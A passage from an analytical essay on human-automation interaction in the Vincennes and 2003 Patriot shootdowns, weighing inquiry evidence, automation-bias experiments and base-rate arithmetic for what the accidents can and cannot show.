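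Other authors consider causes beyond the crew and its screens. The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988* reproduces a 1992 thesis that explains the accident through its organisation and context, as an alternative to stress-based explanations. Ding (2024) covers the *Vincennes*, the Patriot shootdowns, a 2017 warship collision and the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Ding argues that the choices of procurement officials and contractors were "central to how software contributed to accident risks", but accepts that people also made errors.

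Writers on joint human-machine systems and on autonomous weapons use the cases more broadly. Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw (2014) present Patriot as a case study of the myths of automation and add that it is "not a singularity". In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts group both cases with the destruction of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020, under "challenges inherent to human-machine interaction". Four disasters cannot establish that the challenges are inherent rather than merely possible, because the same interaction also takes place in engagements that end well. Bode and Watts also catalogue the automated features of air-defence systems, which can show how far automation has spread but not how often it leads to a wrong decision.

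These readings are less independent than one might assume from their number. The 1992 thesis, for example, took its data from Fogarty's unclassified report and from Senate hearings. If several authors rely on the same inquiry, their agreement does not confirm that the inquiry's facts are correct.

### Several causes at once

The British inquiry found that eight factors contributed to the loss of the Tornado. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because programmers had based them on missiles worldwide instead of those Iraq was known to have. The rules of engagement were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft. Crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes, and the aircraft's route planners had not accounted for where the batteries could fire. The other three factors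 were the Tornado's own identification fault, the battery's isolation and misleading instructions to aircrew.

The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation of the battery, meaning that the battery had no direct link to its headquarters because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. Writers on autonomous weapons could easily misread the word as meaning that the battery fired without human consent.

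Several of the eight factors may have been necessary for the accident. A reply from the Tornado's encrypted identification equipment would have prevented the engagement, and the inquiry thought that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. If an accident requires several conditions together, removing any one of them prevents it. Authors who each blame a different condition can therefore all be right, but none has grounds for calling theirs the main cause. A designer deciding which condition to fix needs to know what each remedy costs and how many other accidents it would prevent, and the number of other accidents cannot be estimated from one case.

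The same difficulty arises with the *Vincennes*. Fogarty listed sixteen considerations behind the captain's decision, and the false report that the aircraft was descending was only part of one. The two senior officers who endorsed Fogarty's report had the same file but disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist thought it "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its true altitude.

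The nearest thing to a comparison is the frigate *Sides*, which was about 18 miles away and followed the same aircraft on its own radar. Two of its crew recalled identifying the aircraft as a civil flight, and its captain judged that it was no threat. But the *Sides* was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading for it. Its captain also considered the lack of radar signals from the aircraft and what an F-14 could do to a ship. The comparison shows that a crew could judge the contact correctly at the time, but it does not isolate the effect of equipment, workload or leadership.

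### Memory, secrecy and hindsight

The computer tapes show that an accident history based on interviews would have been unreliable. Several men on the *Vincennes* remembered the aircraft being at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired or when the missiles hit, but it was at almost 13,000 feet when the ship fired. According to the tapes, it fell past 7,800 feet about half a minute after the first missile hit. Fogarty concluded that one supervisor had remembered this later figure.

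The first public account contained similar errors. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's announcement with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had described an aircraft diving outside its normal air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor. A theory based on the first account would have explained events that did not happen.

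Even the tapes are incomplete: analysts could reconstruct many of the operators' button presses, but not those of the captain, his air-warfare adviser or the tactical action officer, because their display system kept no data that analysts could extract. How these three used information matters most to theories of automation. The record for Patriot is even less complete. The Defense Science Board published only a summary of its classified report, and warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

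Hindsight distorts judgements of what people should have noticed. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, saying he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair. Once investigators know that the target was a friendly aircraft, the evidence of this stands out, but the officer had to find it very quickly among everything else on his screen.

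### A warning from 1992

Hawley's case is stronger than most because he gave his warning in advance. Patriot crews had used automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army left that war very confident in it. In 1992 Hawley wrote a working paper that summarised the research on people and automation and applied it to air defence. He urged the Army to be cautious with automatic mode and "got nowhere". After the 2003 shootdowns, he gave the paper to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A technical specialist on the inquiry told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

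Hawley wrote eleven years before the accidents, so the common objection that an argument was fitted to its cases does not apply. But the specialist already knew about the shootdowns when he compared the paper with them. A general warning is also hard to prove wrong. If there had been no shootdowns by 2003, Hawley could have said that the Army had been lucky so far. A more specific prediction would have stated what share of false tracks crews would accept in an exercise, and how much extra training would reduce it.

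The Army seems to have had opportunities to check predictions of this kind. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occur in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events depart from the script and crews face something unfamiliar. If the Army published how many false tracks it presented in each test and how many the crews rejected, researchers could compare different training, displays and modes, and would have better evidence than another account of the F-18 shootdown could provide.

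These cases are weaker evidence than people assume for the 1951 warning that people make poor monitors. After the shootdowns, an Army general echoed that warning when he described the operators' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". But experiments on vigilance mainly show that people miss signals, and the crew that shot down the Tornado saw the symbol on their screen and acted on it within about a minute. Long quiet periods may have left them with a poor picture of the surrounding traffic, though the British inquiry attributed that to missing communications. On the *Vincennes*, the key crew members had too much to do.

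### Experiments on retargeting Tomahawk missiles

Cummings studied another weapon, the Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile, while the Navy was still designing it. Controllers can send the missile to a new target during flight, which was impossible with earlier versions. The Navy expected to launch as many as 128 missiles in one strike. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain divided the choice of a missile for a new target into steps and asked, for each step, what a controller would fail to learn if a computer took it over.

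They thought that finding the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead should be automated at level 7 or higher on the ten-level scale, because searching 128 missiles by hand would overwhelm a controller. They wanted much less automation for choosing the best of these, because the controller might know something the software would not take into account, such as an intelligence agency's warning to expect another target soon.

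The researchers compared two printed decision aids to find out whether a recommendation would help with this choice. One gave the data on each missile. The other gave the same kind of data and marked suggested solutions with icons. Seventy engineering students trained for about an hour and a half. Six then did poorly on a quiz, and the other 64 took part in two trials each. The researchers recorded how long people took and whether they chose correctly.

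Cummings and Guerlain concluded that more automation does not necessarily improve a controller's performance. They also saw a potential for automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer despite evidence against it, and minimized automation of the retargeting decision in the design. Their concern applied to a computer that only made suggestions, a far lower level of automation than Patriot's automatic mode.

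Unlike an accident inquiry, the experiment included people who chose correctly, and it compared decisions made with and without the computer's suggestions. But the participants were students choosing from a sheet of paper, who had little at stake and had never done the job. The researchers also called the two versions levels 1 and 2, although on their own scale level 2 offers a complete set of options. An aid that highlights suggested solutions is closer to level 3 or 4.

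*The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes more realistic tests with 42 Navy participants. They watched missiles on two computer screens, redirected them when the situation changed, and answered questions that arrived as instant messages. Workload rose and performance fell as the scenarios became more complex and the number of missiles increased. Some participants kept answering messages after an urgent order to retarget a missile, even though the experimenters had repeatedly told them that the messages were the least important task.

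Those who did so tended to perform worse overall, with a correlation of −0.29, so the habit accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in performance. Cummings called the analysis exploratory because she had not planned it in advance. The p-value of 0.008 fits about 80 observations better than 42, so she may have counted sessions by the same person as separate observations, which could make the result look more certain than it is.

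The finding is still relevant to one part of the *Vincennes* case. The captain's air-warfare adviser was also the ship's main radio talker, passing on reports about both the air and surface battles. Fogarty thought combining these duties made it harder for the adviser to assess the contact independently, and recommended taking the radio job away from him. In the Navy tests, trained people let communication crowd out a more urgent task, which makes Fogarty's view more plausible but does not prove that this happened on the *Vincennes*.

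These tests also do not settle whether a particular level of automation is safer. The students worked with different amounts of automation but were not naval controllers. In the tests with Navy participants, Cummings varied the workload and did not compare levels of automation.

### Levels assigned afterwards

None of the official accident accounts used the Fitts list or the ten levels, so anyone testing either framework against the accidents has to assign functions and levels afterwards. For the Tornado, the British inquiry describes a crew who decided to launch, which suggests level 5. The Defense Science Board's phrase "largely automatic" suggests level 6, at which the machine fires unless somebody stops it. The public accounts do not establish which level is correct.

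Sources also conflict on the F-18 shootdown. Hawley describes a launcher that fired because it was in automatic mode. The AI Incident Database, which reprints The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), reports in its heading for the same shootdown that the pilot died "upon approval to fire". It also attributes the Patriot that hit the Tornado to the US Air Force, although an Army crew fired it. A researcher who used such headings to count accidents by level of automation would get the wrong count.

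The Fitts list is flexible enough that the *Vincennes* case can be used as evidence for or against it. A defender can point out that people failed to read a number correctly and pass it on, a routine job better suited to a machine. A critic can answer that people also failed at perception and judgment, which the list counts among human strengths. The four-stage model at least requires the analyst to state where each error occurred, but a single accident still can't show how different levels of automation compare.

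### The engagements that went right

Accounts of failures leave out the times when the same arrangement worked. In 2003 Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The crews also engaged two friendly aircraft, so two of the eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were mistakes.

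That percentage says as much about the war as about Patriot. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If $N$ is the number of friendly sorties, $p$ the chance that a battery fires on one of them, and $M$ the number of real missiles it engages, the share of engagements that are mistakes is about

$$\frac{pN}{M + pN}.$$

With $M = 9$ and two mistakes in 41,000 sorties, the share is $2/11$, or about 18 per cent. In a war with 200 enemy missiles and the same number of sorties, a battery with the same error rate would have a share of $2/202$, or about 1 per cent. The board made a related point when it wrote that the operating protocol suited heavy missile attacks but matched the conditions in Iraq poorly.

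Counting by sortie instead gives one accident in about 20,500, but two accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if every sortie carried the same independent risk, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. The risk also changed during the war, because after the second shootdown the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire and they launched nothing more.

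These figures still do not show whether automatic mode was a mistake. An analyst would also need to know how many real missiles and friendly aircraft the crews faced in each mode, and what happened to them. Semi-automatic crews might have spared both aircraft, but they might also have let a missile through. Hawley himself thinks that a large missile attack requires a high level of automation, because people supervising each engagement too closely could not keep up.

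Fogarty's report gives a partial count of encounters in the Gulf. In the month before the shootdown, American ships there challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. This helps explain why a crew might expect a challenged aircraft to be military. The count would be more useful if the report also gave what each crew believed about the aircraft, what their equipment showed and how close they came to firing.

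Comparing two systems is another way to avoid relying on a single failure. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, contrasts the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis as a case study in organisational policy and procedure. The approach is promising, but the two systems also differ in their equipment, crews and surroundings. The choice of period matters too, since an analyst who looked only at 1988 would identify an Aegis ship as the failure.

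### What a single failure can refute

Despite these problems, accidents can supply evidence that experiments cannot. If one encounter in 20,500 ends in an accident, a researcher would need to simulate about 61,000 encounters for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. At five minutes each, that would take more than 5,000 hours. Experimenters can save time by feeding in false tracks, but they then learn only how crews respond to false tracks, not how often the real system produces them. Experimenters also cannot ethically put a crew under fire or make its members believe they have minutes to live.

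Commanders added the standby arrangement as a safeguard after the first shootdown, but it contributed to the second, the F-18 accident. Nobody had planned to test for this interaction. Much of the value of such a case is that it suggests new experiments, since an experimenter can now recreate the situation in a simulator and measure how many officers understand what the order will do.

A single case can also refute a universal claim, such as the claim that a person with the power to stop a mistaken attack will always do so. American policy required "positive human control" of systems such as Patriot. Hawley complains that nobody had clearly defined the term, and that officials sometimes treated "a warm body at the system's control station" as enough. Before the F-18 was hit, people were at their stations under an officer's supervision and had the means to abort the missile in flight, but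 nobody did. The case refutes the claim whether the officer had the evidence he needed and did not use it, as the Army board concluded, or could not reasonably have recognised it in time, as Hawley argues.

The *Vincennes* case refutes a different claim, that a mistaken attack cannot happen when the equipment has correct data and a person makes the decision. Neither accident refutes the weaker claim that operators usually catch such mistakes. Patriot crews would have shot down two friendly aircraft whether they had received 100 false tracks and rejected 98 of them or received two and rejected none.
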